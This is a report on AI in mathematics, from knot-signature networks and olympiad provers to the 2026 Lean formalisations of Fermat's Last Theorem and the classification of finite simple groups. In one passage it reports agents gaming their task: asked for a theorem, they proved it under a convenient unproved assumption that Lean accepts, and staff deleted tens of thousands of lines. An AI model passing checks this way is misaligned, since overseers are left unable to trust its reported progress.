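Juhász and Lackenby applied the method to knots, closed loops in space. Mathematicians can study a knot by measuring the geometry of the space around it, which gives quantities such as a volume, or by calculating whole numbers, such as the signature, from a drawing of it. Nobody knew of a close relation between the signature and the geometry. The network correctly predicted the signature from the geometric quantities for about 78% of knots, and attribution identified three of those quantities as the most important. Juhász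 and Lackenby used these three to define a new quantity, the "natural slope", and conjectured that it differs from twice the signature by at most a constant times the volume, plus another constant.

That conjecture was false. They found counterexamples among specially constructed knots, and then proved a corrected version:

```text
|2 · signature − slope|  ≤  c · volume / r³
```

Here c is a fixed number, and r is small when the space around the knot contains very short closed loops. A small r weakens the bound, which allows for the knots that were counterexamples to the first version. The network had learned from typical examples, and its output did not reveal these exceptions.

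Williamson's problem came from the symmetric groups, which consist of all the ways to reorder N objects. A Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial belongs to a pair of reorderings and contains information about the symmetries they describe. The reorderings between these two form a graph called a Bruhat interval. According to a conjecture from the 1980s, the polynomial depends only on the shape of this graph, not on which reorderings its points stand for. A network learned to predict the polynomials from the unlabelled graphs, and attribution emphasised edges that correspond to a particular kind of swap. Williamson then found that each interval splits into a part like a many-dimensional cube and a part from a smaller symmetric group, and proved a formula for the polynomial based on this split.

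The formula does not prove the conjecture, because choosing the standard splitting still requires the labels. Davies and colleagues conjectured that any splitting of this kind gives the same answer, which would prove the original conjecture for symmetric groups, and they checked this on about three million intervals. Grant Barkley and Christian Gaetz later adapted the cube splittings to prove the original conjecture for a much larger class of intervals than before. Neither had been part of the original project, so the idea had begun to change where other mathematicians looked.

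The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the title's claim in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021). He thought ordinary statistics would probably have been enough for the knot result, and that the work on symmetric groups, where the network mattered more, resembled what experimental mathematicians had done for decades. In his view, the networks mainly narrowed many possible conjectures to a few worth studying. Liu and colleagues (2024) gave his point about the knot result some support in *KAN*, where a different kind of network with about 200 adjustable numbers predicted the signature slightly better than the original network, which had about 300,000.

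Davis's criticism is a strong argument against the method's novelty, but a weaker one against the claim that it guided mathematicians. Telling an expert which three quantities to study changes where the expert looks, even if a simpler method could have done it. But the mathematicians had already chosen which two kinds of data to compare, and they later invented the slope and the splitting themselves, so the networks guided them only in the middle of the work. Ochigame counts such exploratory analyses among the least controversial forms of automation because the resulting proofs are ordinary.

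### Discovery without proof, and proof without discovery

In these cases the four tasks fell to people and programs as follows.

| Program | Choosing the question | Finding the route | Checking | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | program, but already known | nobody | examples only | Lenat |
| Graffiti | program, within Fajtlowicz's limits | people | people | people |
| AURA (semigroups) | Kaplansky | people, with the program's help | people and program | people |
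| EQP | Robbins | Winker, then EQP | people | people, later |
| Davies's networks | people, narrowed by attribution | people | people | people |

Colton noted in 2002 that Graffiti had found theorems without proving them, while EQP had proved an important theorem it hadn't discovered. Some people had announced in 1996 that Simon's prediction had come true, but Simon and Newell had predicted both discovery and proof.

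Colton did know of programs that had done both on a small scale. Otter, for example, looked for a single equation that could replace all the usual axioms for a group. It went through computer-generated formulas and tried to prove each one equivalent to the axioms. One that passed, with a dash for the inverse, was

```text
x(y(((zz′)(uy)′)x))′ = u
```

In a group, zz′ cancels, then y, then x, leaving only u. The hard part is proving the converse, that this one equation implies all the group laws. Kenneth Kunen later proved that no shorter equation would be enough. Shang-Ching Chou's geometry prover also found theorems that he believed to be new. Colton allowed that such results might one day seem important, but mathematicians did not consider them important in 2002.

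Colton considered several explanations. Simon complained to him that researchers had abandoned heuristics for methods that are guaranteed to find a proof eventually but fail on hard problems because there are too many possibilities to search. Colton thought this a little unfair, since some provers did use heuristics. He also blamed a lack of interest among mathematicians, many of whom told him they already had all the computer tools they wanted. And far more research had gone into proving theorems than into forming concepts and conjectures, so computers were better at proving what a user suggested than at suggesting anything interesting. Colton concluded that no computer had yet both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians accepted as important.

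## How do language models search for proofs?

Earlier automated provers lacked a good general way to choose the next step, but a language model can learn one from examples. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and it writes by repeatedly drawing one according to these probabilities. Proof assistants display an unfinished proof as text and accept tactics as text, so researchers can train a model to read the proof and write the next tactic.

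OpenAI's GPT-f worked similarly in 2020, using Metamath's proof language. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), reports that Metamath's main library accepted 23 of GPT-f's proofs, which were shorter than the existing ones.

### Predicting the next tactic

In the Lean proof about even numbers, the proof state after the two `obtain` lines is:

```text
m n j : Nat
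hj : m = 2 * j
k : Nat
hk : n = 2 * k
⊢ IsEven (m + n)
```

The goal follows the sign ⊢, and the lines above it list what the proof can use. A model might propose four tactics, shown here with invented probabilities:

| Tactic | Probability | What Lean does |
|---|---|---|
| `exists j + k` | 0.60 | accepts it; the goal becomes m + n = 2 * (j + k) |
| `rw [hj, hk]` | 0.25 | accepts it; the goal becomes IsEven (2 * j + 2 * k) |
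| `exists j * k` | 0.10 | accepts it; the goal becomes m + n = 2 * (j * k) |
| `exact hj` | 0.05 | rejects it, because `hj` does not prove the goal |

The search program discards the rejected tactic. Lean accepts `exists j * k`, even though the new goal is false when m and n are both 2, because Lean checks only that a step is legal, not whether it can lead to a proof. The program therefore keeps all three new states, picks the most promising, gets more tactics for it from the model, and repeats this until one branch has no goals left.

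A simple way to rank the states is to multiply the probabilities of all the tactics that led to each one. This puts long proofs at a disadvantage, since every extra tactic makes the product smaller. Ten good tactics with a probability of 0.5 each give a product below 0.001, so the state they lead to ranks below one reached by a single bad tactic with a probability of 0.01. The BFS-Prover system adjusts the ranking for length so that the search goes deeper.

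In the earlier example of the search explosion, 20 possible moves at each of 10 steps gave about 10¹³ paths. If a model narrows the choices at each step from 20 to 2, only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths are left. But the right tactic has to be one of the two each time. If the model includes it 90% of the time at each step, it will include it at all 10 steps only about 35% of the time.

Provers make up for a low success rate by making many attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The probability that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of finding at least one proof is about 87%. This is useful only because the kernel can identify a correct proof among the failures. Repetition doesn't help if the model never proposes the key idea, and it helps less than calculated here if the attempts share mistakes.

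Test scores depend on how many attempts a system makes. Jiang and colleagues compare results on miniF2F, a collection of formal problems from school competitions and courses. In 2021 a prover solved 29% of the test problems with eight attempts at each. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 63.5% in 2024, but it made 32 runs of 6,400 generations each. Seed-Prover solved 243 of the 244 test problems in 2025, which left the test almost useless for comparing strong systems.

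### Learning from successful proofs

Models usually start by learning from proofs people wrote. Mathlib provided about 300,000 training examples for one prover, each pairing a proof state with the tactic somebody used there. That is a small number for training a language model, but expert iteration produces more. The model tries to prove many statements, the proof assistant checks which attempts succeeded, and the researchers train the model on the successful proofs. The improved model can then prove some harder statements, and those proofs become examples for the next round.

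Reinforcement learning gives each attempt a reward and adjusts the model to make high-reward choices more likely. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), in *Thinking Machines*, point out that the reward often comes only at the end. If an attempt fails after 50 tactics, the reward doesn't show which one was the mistake. Some systems also use Lean's feedback to reward the legal tactics before the first error, though a legal tactic may still be a bad choice.

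Both methods need statements of suitable difficulty. A model learns little from statements it can always prove, and it gets no successful examples from those it can never prove. People had formalised far too few problems to provide enough suitable statements, so researchers turned to autoformalisation, in which a language model translates problems written in ordinary language into formal statements.

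Translation errors matter less here than they would in a published theorem. Even a false statement, such as the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allowed 0, is useful because a prover can learn by disproving it.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind combined these methods in AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Its network has three billion adjustable numbers. For each proof state, it produces a list of tactics with probabilities and an estimate of how many more tactics the proof will need. The estimate gives the search a measure of progress that older provers lacked.

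The team began its autoformalisation with about 2,500 problems that experts had formalised by hand. To improve the translator, a small version of AlphaProof tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to an expert's, and the translations it proved equivalent became training examples. The final translator got 60% of a set of 50 Olympiad problems right at the first attempt, with 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. From about a million ordinary problems, the team produced about 80 million formal statements, including several versions of the same problem.

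During training, AlphaProof tried to either prove or disprove these statements, with the choice made at random. The program that assigned the statements favoured new ones and ones that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it allowed more searching after a failure. The network learned only from successful proofs and disproofs.

AlphaProof subtracted one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs scored better. If a tactic split the goal into two parts that needed three and five more tactics, AlphaProof counted only the longer part, for a score of −5 instead of −8. This rewarded splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

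The search has to choose between tactics that have worked well so far and tactics it has hardly tried. It scores each of them with a formula, given here in slightly simplified form:

```text
score  =  Q + c · P · √N / (n + 1)
```

Q is higher when the tactic seems to lead to a shorter proof, and P is the probability the network assigns to the tactic. N counts all visits to tactics at this state, n counts visits to this tactic, and c controls how much the search explores.

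Suppose that c is 1 and N is 100. Tactic A has Q = 0.6, P = 0.5 and 91 visits, so it scores about 0.65. Tactic B has lower values, Q = 0.3 and P = 0.4, but only nine visits, so it scores 0.70. The search tries B next. If Q stays the same for both, B's score drops below A's after two more visits and the search returns to A.

When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest, because proofs of the other parts are useless unless that one is also proved.

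The main training took about 80,000 TPU days, equivalent to running 4,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) for 20 days. Hubert and colleagues found that training greatly reduced the amount of searching needed. The trained network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 search steps each, a rate that earlier versions could not reach even with far more steps.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof went through another round of training on the problem itself. A Gemini language model generated hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof learned from those it could prove or disprove. On past Olympiad problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 33% with two minutes of chip time per problem and 44% with 12 hours. The extra training raised this to 58% and took an average of 500 chip days per problem.

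In July 2024, AlphaProof attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems worth seven points each. Experts wrote formal versions of the five non-geometry problems, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the geometry problem. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones and then tried to prove the rest.

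AlphaProof took two to three days to solve each of three problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. The geometry problem brought the total to 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind (2024) called this the first AI result at silver-medal level but acknowledged that current systems still struggled with general mathematical problems.

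The Olympiad's organisers chose the problems, AlphaProof found the proofs, and Lean checked them. People had to ensure that the formal statements matched the original problems. They also had to translate the finished proofs back into ordinary language, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) note in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

Many later Lean provers write a whole proof at once and use Lean's error messages to repair it. Others start with an outline in ordinary language, turn it into a formal sketch with gaps, and fill the gaps one by one. Numina-Lean-Agent connects a general coding model to Lean and a search engine, without special training for proofs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the systems that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, an American competition for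 undergraduates. A good enough general model could therefore do without much of AlphaProof's specialised training.

### Proofs in ordinary language

At the 2025 Olympiad, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think model read the official problems and wrote solutions in ordinary language, without using Lean, within the 4.5 hours contestants have. It explored several possible solutions at once and combined them before answering. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators graded its work by the same criteria as the students', and Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the graders found most of the solutions "easy to follow".

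OpenAI reached the same score with an experimental general-purpose model. The company had not entered the competition and had former medallists grade the model's answers. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that OpenAI released its results before Google.

A year later, models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so.

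Unlike AlphaProof, the model wrote in ordinary language, so it explained its proofs as well as finding them, but people had to check them instead of Lean. People could check six short solutions, but human checking is too slow for a program that produces thousands of attempts at a research problem.

One remedy is to have a language model check the proof too. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) instruct the checking model to go through the solution step by step and report problems without correcting them. It must distinguish gaps in the justification from critical errors, such as inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. (With 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, this would give 2 > 4.) The model that wrote the solution then revises it using the report. With publicly available models, this loop also solved five of the 2025 problems.

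*DeepSeekMath-V2* trained a generator to write proofs, a verifier to check them and a "meta-verifier" to check the verifier, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). But a language model's criticism can be wrong, even when many models agree with it. Unlike Lean's kernel, a model can accept a false step because the argument sounds plausible.

In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) put formalisation at the end. Once the verifier accepts a written proof, the prover translates it into Lean. A person compares the formal assumptions and conclusion with the original theorem, and Lean checks the rest. If everything passes, the formal proof is valid, even if the written one is not. The human check took much longer than Le Duc and Liberti expected, and they warned readers not to treat any of the proofs in their report as correct yet.

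### Rethlas

Researchers at Peking University and elsewhere built Rethlas to apply the same kind of loop to research problems. Its generator writes a proof as a series of lemmas, and its verifier looks for errors and gaps. The loop ends only when the verifier finds none.

Liu (2026), who helped to develop Rethlas, explains in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* why the generator and verifier have different memories. Liu compares them to an author and a referee. The generator keeps its notes between rounds so that it can build on partial results and avoid repeating failures. The verifier starts afresh each time and is given only the proof and its references, because the reasoning behind the proof might make a wrong step look more convincing.

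Rethlas gives its generator written instructions for habits that mathematicians find useful, such as trying small examples, looking for counterexamples and dividing a problem into parts. The generator can also use Matlas, a search engine for mathematical statements. Rethlas blocks searching in every other round so that the generator does not rely entirely on the literature.

Ju and colleagues tested Rethlas on a question D. D. Anderson published in 2014, which asks whether one property of certain rings always implies a stronger one. Rings are number systems with addition, subtraction and multiplication. Both properties concern shrinking sequences of special subsets called ideals. The stronger property requires every such sequence to shrink in a controlled way, while the weaker one requires this only of sequences whose ideals have nothing but 0 in common.

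Rethlas first searched the literature, which led it to an easier task. It could show that the answer is no by constructing a ring that has the weaker property but has a quotient (a simplified version in which some elements become equal) that lacks it. The generator drafted three plans for constructing such a ring, and two failed. While trying them, it found a theorem by Jensen about which rings have a given completion, a larger ring with certain missing limits filled in.

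The generator applied this theorem to a completion made of power series in x, y and z with x² = yz, and obtained the required ring. It had a full proof after about 45 minutes. Ju and colleagues think the connection would be very hard to find without expertise in the area.

A second system, Archon, then formalised the proof in about 80 hours, roughly a hundred times as long as Rethlas had taken to find it. Archon filled in details that the written proof had left out, and people reviewed a simplified version of the formal statement. Apart from that review and Anderson's choice of the question, machines did all the work of finding and checking the proof.

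Another test shows how a language model can miss an error that formalisation would expose. The mathematician Brian Conrad suggested a question about algebraic groups, and Rethlas answered it with a proof that was correct except for one citation. Rethlas's instructions required it to quote every outside theorem in full, but the theorem it needed was in a copyrighted book. It instead cited a related theorem from a survey, whose statement did not include the fact that the proof used. In Lean, the proof would have failed at that point unless somebody had proved or assumed the missing fact.

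Rethlas explained its proofs but did not look for their wider significance. In one case, it found a counterexample to a conjecture that all the roots of certain polynomials are real. Mathematicians then turned the construction into a general method, gave it a geometric interpretation, and used it to refute a second conjecture, about the coefficients of the same polynomials. Rethlas had not been asked to consider this second conjecture and did not mention it.

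### Dividing a proof among many agents

A single generator works on one draft at a time and rereads it in every round, so a very long proof eventually makes the draft too long for the model to handle well. Failed attempts can also get in the way. Ju and colleagues found that Archon gave up on difficult lemmas more readily as failures accumulated in its working text, so they added a separate planning agent that starts each time with a fresh context.

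*Danus* (2026) describes a system that runs several copies of Rethlas's generator as workers, each on a small problem. A worker submits a statement with a proof to the verifier. If the verifier accepts it, the statement becomes a "fact" that all the workers can use. The system keeps a "fact graph" of which facts depend on which others, so if somebody later discovers an error, it can remove the false fact and everything that depends on it.

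A main agent plans the work and assigns tasks, but it has no tool for adding facts. In the published experiments, it also consulted a stronger model about once an hour. Unproved ideas and failed approaches go into a separate shared memory, so workers can learn from them without treating them as established. The search ends when the original theorem enters the fact graph. The main agent then writes a paper from the graph.

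Liu describes a test on a problem about matroids, which are structures that generalise the idea of independence in geometry. The mathematician Ronnie Cheng had already solved it and delayed posting his paper so that the developers could try their systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress, and Rethlas produced three drafts that its own verifier rejected. Danus solved the problem in about five days with seven workers. The workers collected 3,157 facts, and the final proof used 499 of them.

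This result supports dividing the work, but it also supports using much more computing power. Jiang and colleagues say that such comparisons need equal budgets, since adding agents usually also increases the number of attempts. Liu's examples come from the systems' developers and do not separate the two effects.

Dividing a proof also makes the verifier's mistakes more serious, because every part must be right. If each of 499 facts independently has a 0.1% chance of being false, the chance that all are true is only about 61%. With a 1% chance of error, it falls below 1%. *Turing Agent* (2026), a paper on a system that uses formal verification, distinguishes formal checking from the language-model reviews that Danus uses to accept facts.

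Liu and others developed OSVerify to make those reviews stricter. One agent looks for possible errors, and another decides whether each is real and serious. In tests with deliberately weak models, the developers allowed OSVerify to reject at most 5% of correct solutions. Among 200 solutions, it caught about 85% of the wrong ones, compared with 54% for a single model. On solutions to research problems from the First Proof test, it caught 58%, which makes it far less reliable than a kernel.

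Pharos, the successor to Danus, came out in September 2026 and uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With this stronger model, each worker can spend an hour or two on a harder fact instead of about ten minutes on a small one. The main agent keeps a list of possible routes, starting with techniques from the literature, and each worker receives instructions only for its own route.

In one test, Pharos looked for a new proof of a result in algebraic geometry that implies the Hartshorne conjecture, a statement already known to be true. GPT-6 Astra Pro had failed to find a solution despite many rounds of mathematical advice from people. Pharos found a proof in just under 20 hours without human help. It explored seven main routes and combined two of them in the final proof, which used only four of the 273 facts it had collected. When it started with hints from an expert, it found the same proof in under 12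 hours.

In both systems, a person chooses the problem, and the system plans the work, searches for a route to a proof, does the first check and drafts the explanation. Liu reports, though, that mathematicians found Danus's papers hard to read quickly because the papers compressed too many steps and used unusual notation. Pharos gives each section of the paper its own writer and verifier, and another verifier reads the whole paper.

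## How much human work does it take to formalise a known proof?

When a theorem has an accepted proof, mathematicians have already chosen the question and found the argument. Someone still has to write that argument in a form that a proof assistant's kernel can check, and until recently people did nearly all of this by hand. The time they spend is a fair measure of how much work it takes to use a proof assistant, and it fell abruptly in 2026.

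### Years of work by hand

Gonthier formalised the four-colour theorem in Rocq between 2000 and 2005, at first with Benjamin Werner. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. The 1976 proof relied on a computer to check its many cases, which made some mathematicians uneasy. Gonthier started from a shorter proof from the 1990s with 633 cases. He wrote about 60,000 lines, covering both the written argument and the program that checks the cases, and found no serious error.

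Gonthier's next project was to formalise the Odd Order Theorem, which Walter Feit and John Thompson had proved in 1963 in 255 pages. It says that every finite group with an odd number of elements breaks down completely into the simplest groups, the cyclic groups of prime size. Gonthier and 14 colleagues finished in September 2012, after six years. They wrote about 150,000 lines, but only some 40,000 correspond to the two books they were following. The rest is general algebra that the books assume. The team had to correct or rephrase a few arguments, but getting the libraries right took most of the time.

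Thomas Hales turned to formal proof because nobody could fully check his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a grocer's pile of oranges. He had announced the proof in 1998, and after four years the referees would say only that they were 99% certain of it. Hales started the Flyspeck project in 2003 and it finished in August 2014. It had 22 authors and produced hundreds of thousands of lines in HOL Light and Isabelle. Checking the inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time. During the project, Hales and his colleagues reorganised the proof and published a list of errata, but the errors did not invalidate the theorem.

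Jiang and colleagues note how much expert effort these three projects put into specifying the theorems, building libraries and maintaining the code.

### What Peter Scholze learned

The Liquid Tensor Experiment was different because the proof was new and Scholze had doubts about it. He and Dustin Clausen had proved a theorem about "liquid" vector spaces, part of a theory for doing algebra with objects that have a notion of closeness, such as the real numbers. Scholze had been obsessed with the proof for much of 2019 and suspected that nobody else had dared to go through the details. In December 2020 he asked for a formal check.

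Johan Commelin led more than a dozen volunteers, who worked in Lean from a detailed written plan. They finished the hardest part in about six months and the whole theorem in July 2022, after 19 months and tens of thousands of lines of code. The proof was correct apart from small slips. One slip, which worried Scholze for a day, was that the argument used a minimum that does not always exist. It was easy to repair, but it was the kind of oversight he had feared, and he thought a human referee would probably have missed it.

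In an interview on Buzzard's blog in June 2021, Scholze said he had also learned what makes his proof work. He had not understood why it had to move from the real numbers to a more complicated ring. To prove a standard lemma, the volunteers had to formalise a lot of convex geometry, which made him see that the proof turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about whole numbers. Commelin found that a simple explicit construction could replace a piece of advanced theory.

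Scholze also praised Lean, concluding that it had really helped in understanding the proof. While looking for the proof, he had been unable to keep all its objects in his head at once. Lean always displays the current goal, and Commelin, who formalised the central theorem, told him he had done so while seeing only a step or two ahead.

By this report's standard, though, Lean did not guide Scholze. He chose the question, he and Clausen had found the route, and people noticed both the convexity and the simplification. Because Lean required every detail, they had examined a part of the proof they would otherwise have skipped. Of the four tasks, the experiment helped Scholze with checking and, more unexpectedly, with explaining. No earlier formalisation had helped a proof's author so much.

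### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Machines began to take over the writing with sphere packing in higher dimensions. Maryna Viazovska had found the densest packing in dimension 8 and then, with colleagues, in dimension 24. Sidharth Hariharan and others were formalising the dimension 8 proof by hand when Gauss, an AI system from the company Math Inc., completed the formalisation. Auguste Poiroux of Math Inc. told Scientific American that for dimension 24 the company gave Gauss only the paper, which Gauss turned into about 120,000 lines of Lean. Poiroux added that many areas of mathematics still lacked the building blocks in Lean for this to work.

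Fermat's Last Theorem was in such an area. Buzzard had been leading a project to formalise it since 2024. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, his slides on the project, he recalls that he and several collaborators spent most of 2025 on a single result, that a certain space of functions is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians had known this since the 1960s, and he could have assumed it, but he wanted its ingredients in Mathlib.

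On 7 August 2026 a small team at Anthropic set dozens of copies of its model Claude to work on the theorem. They finished on 17 August with 13 million lines of Lean. According to Anthropic, earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, credits to Tianyi Peng, Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. Like Danus, Prove2Me keeps a graph of which statements depend on which, so an agent can see what still needs a proof. It also stores statements and proofs in separate files, which avoids a lot of repeated checking in Lean.

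The agents followed a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles's argument. A counterexample to Fermat's claim would give an elliptic curve with odd properties. Wiles's method shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function, and a theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that there is another modular form, of a kind known not to exist. Each step relies on deep theorems that were not in Mathlib, and the agents proved the special cases they needed. They often misjudged how long that would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the remaining work on a theorem of Barry Mazur's, and they finished that work the same evening.

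People contributed very little to the run. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. Peng, who directed the work, sometimes set the agents' priorities, such as finishing Mazur's theorem soon. But four people had designed the platform, and the agents had Mathlib and parts of Buzzard's project to build on.

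Much of the remaining cost was computing. The agents produced about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words). *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, in The Next Web, estimates that these would cost $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model. Buzzard's grant is £1 million over five years, but it also pays for things that Anthropic did not attempt. Smaller jobs are now cheap. Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes, in three days.

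### The classification in twenty-four days

All finite groups are built from simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification of finite simple groups sorts all of these simple groups into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof, which takes up roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. The Odd Order Theorem is one early step in the proof.

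In January 2026, a team mostly from Tsinghua University in Beijing began formalising this literature with FormaTheoria, a system of AI agents that works from the original books and papers. By August it had formalised four of the major theorems, including the Odd Order Theorem, in 994,000 lines. The journalist Han Yangmei, 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, contrasts these seven months with the six years that Gonthier's group of 15 took to formalise the Odd Order Theorem alone. Zhou Yuan, one of the researchers, thought that the full classification was still very far off.

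On 26 October the company Axiom Math released a formalisation of the whole classification of finite simple groups, in 43.1 million lines of Lean. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to write it in 24 days. About 1.2 million of the lines came from an earlier project, Qiuzhen-CFSG.

| Theorem | Formal proof finished | Who wrote it | Time | Lines |
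|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 2005 | Gonthier, at first with Werner | 5 years | 60,000 |
| Odd Order Theorem | 2012 | 15 people | 6 years | 150,000 |
| Kepler conjecture | 2014 | 22 people | 11 years | hundreds of thousands |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | 2022 | over a dozen people | 19 months | tens of thousands |
| Sphere packing, dimension 24 | 2026 | Gauss, from the paper alone | – | 120,000 |
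| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2026 | dozens of agents, directed by one researcher | 11 days | 13 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 2026 | dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff | 24 days | 43.1 million |

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors, four of them as the core team. If all 31 had worked on all 24 days, the total would be about two person-years, for a proof some sixty times as long as Feit and Thompson's paper. The same crude calculation gives 90 person-years for the Odd Order Theorem. Both figures are too high, since few people on either project worked on it full time, and the lower one leaves out the years spent on Mathlib and Axiom's own software. Even so, the difference is too large to be explained by the method of counting.

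### What people still had to do

Axiom's staff spent much of their time planning. According to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet Synced (机器之心), they began with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, which the agents claimed one by one. On 13 October, dozens of agents wrote code all day but completed only one milestone. The remaining tasks were too big, and an agent could prove one lemma after another without getting measurably closer to the goal. The staff divided the tasks further and required agents to explain how the small results would combine into the one they needed.

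Agents also sometimes proved the wrong theorem. Asked for a theorem T, an agent would prove "if A, then T", where A was a convenient assumption that nobody had proved. Lean accepts this because it is a valid theorem. The staff had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on such assumptions. The finished proof cannot depend on an unproved assumption if the final theorem is stated without it, but the mistake can waste days.

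The final statement therefore needs a person's attention more than anything else in the project. For some theorems this is easy. The Odd Order Theorem, which *odd-order*, a separate project, also proved in Lean in July 2026, takes two lines:

```lean
theorem odd_order (G : Type) [Group G] [Finite G]
    (h : Odd (Nat.card G)) : IsSolvable G
```

Every term here comes from Mathlib, where people have used and reviewed it for years. A reader who accepts these definitions can ignore the project's other definitions, because a bad definition in the middle of the proof may make the proof harder but cannot make its conclusion false. The same is true of Fermat's Last Theorem, where a program confirmed that the statement matched Mathlib's. Anthropic could therefore leave the remaining statements to the agents. The agents checked one another's statements, and on the last day one found a counterexample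 to a lemma that another had approved that morning.

Prove2Me checks each theorem assuming that the theorems it cites are true, so two theorems that cited each other could both look proved. After the run, the agents' results had to pass a second check, made from the source code, of the whole chain of theorems.

The classification is much harder to state than either theorem, because its statement contains the list. van Doorn (2019) had written such a statement by hand in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*. He defined most of the 26 exceptional groups by generators and equations, and used an axiom that let him leave out the proofs. As with any formal statement, the dangerous mistakes are those that make it too easy to prove, such as defining one of the families too broadly. So far only Axiom itself has reviewed its definitions, and mathematicians outside the company still have to check them.

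People formalising a proof also have to choose among correct definitions, since the kernel accepts any of them. Generators and equations define a group in a line or two but show almost nothing about it. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) instead builds eight of the families and 15 of the exceptional groups from codes, lattices and geometries, which keeps the symmetries that people will want to use in later work.

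### Errors in the published proofs

Buzzard had put the chance that Wiles's proof was correct at 99.9%, and he wrote that the formal version "adds nothing" to the mathematics. Formalising the classification turned up more problems. Most were misprints, wrong entries in tables or missing assumptions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record.

One error was in the long work by Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith that in 2004 filled a famous gap in the proof. A lemma there states that two quantities are equal, and the agents found a group for which one is 1 and the other is 2. Changing the equation to an inequality corrected the lemma, but a later argument had used the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the missing cases.

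The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which lists the possibilities for unbalanced groups. An involution is an element t that is not the identity but gives the identity when applied twice, and its centraliser is the set of elements that commute with it. O(H) is the largest normal subgroup of H with an odd number of elements (a normal subgroup is one that can be factored out). Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that a group G is unbalanced if, for some involution t with centraliser C, O(C) does not lie inside O(G).

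The agents found an error in John Walter's 1986 proof that had stood for forty years, though the theorem itself is true. Walter took a certain family of simple groups and assumed that the simple groups inside the relevant centralisers would belong to the same family, but they don't always. For example, PSL₂(49), a group of 2 × 2 matrices over a number system with 49 elements, leads to PSL₂(7), which Walter's family excludes.

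Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists in the classification, and a theory that Solomon had published in 1976 suggested a way round the problem. The agents then went beyond assistance by formulating and proving a new theorem that completed the argument. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter argument in the older literature that did not need the new theorem.

Elsewhere in these projects, the machines wrote nearly every line, but by this report's standard they were still assisting, because people had chosen the theorems and written the papers that supplied the ideas.

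### A library too large to read

The QED plan of Boyer's group was to put all important mathematics in one public, machine-checked system. In quantity, 2026 came closer to that than the previous three decades combined. Buzzard noted in *FLT*, on his blog Xena, that Fermat's Last Theorem was the last item on Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems to formalise. In November Axiom formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages, in 16 million lines. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents the result as a reusable library, in which permanent tags link every formal statement to the passage it came from. Such a library is closer to the QED plan than a single huge theorem is, and much more useful to someone formalising the next paper.

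The three big projects of 2026 are still separate from Mathlib, and together they are almost thirty times its size. Anthropic concedes that its proof is not in a form Mathlib would accept. Mathlib does not accept reviews by AI, its human reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-generated code, and about 3,000 proposed changes were already open in September. Contributors took nine years to write Mathlib's 2.5 million lines. At that rate, they would need more than 45 years to add the 13 million lines about Fermat.

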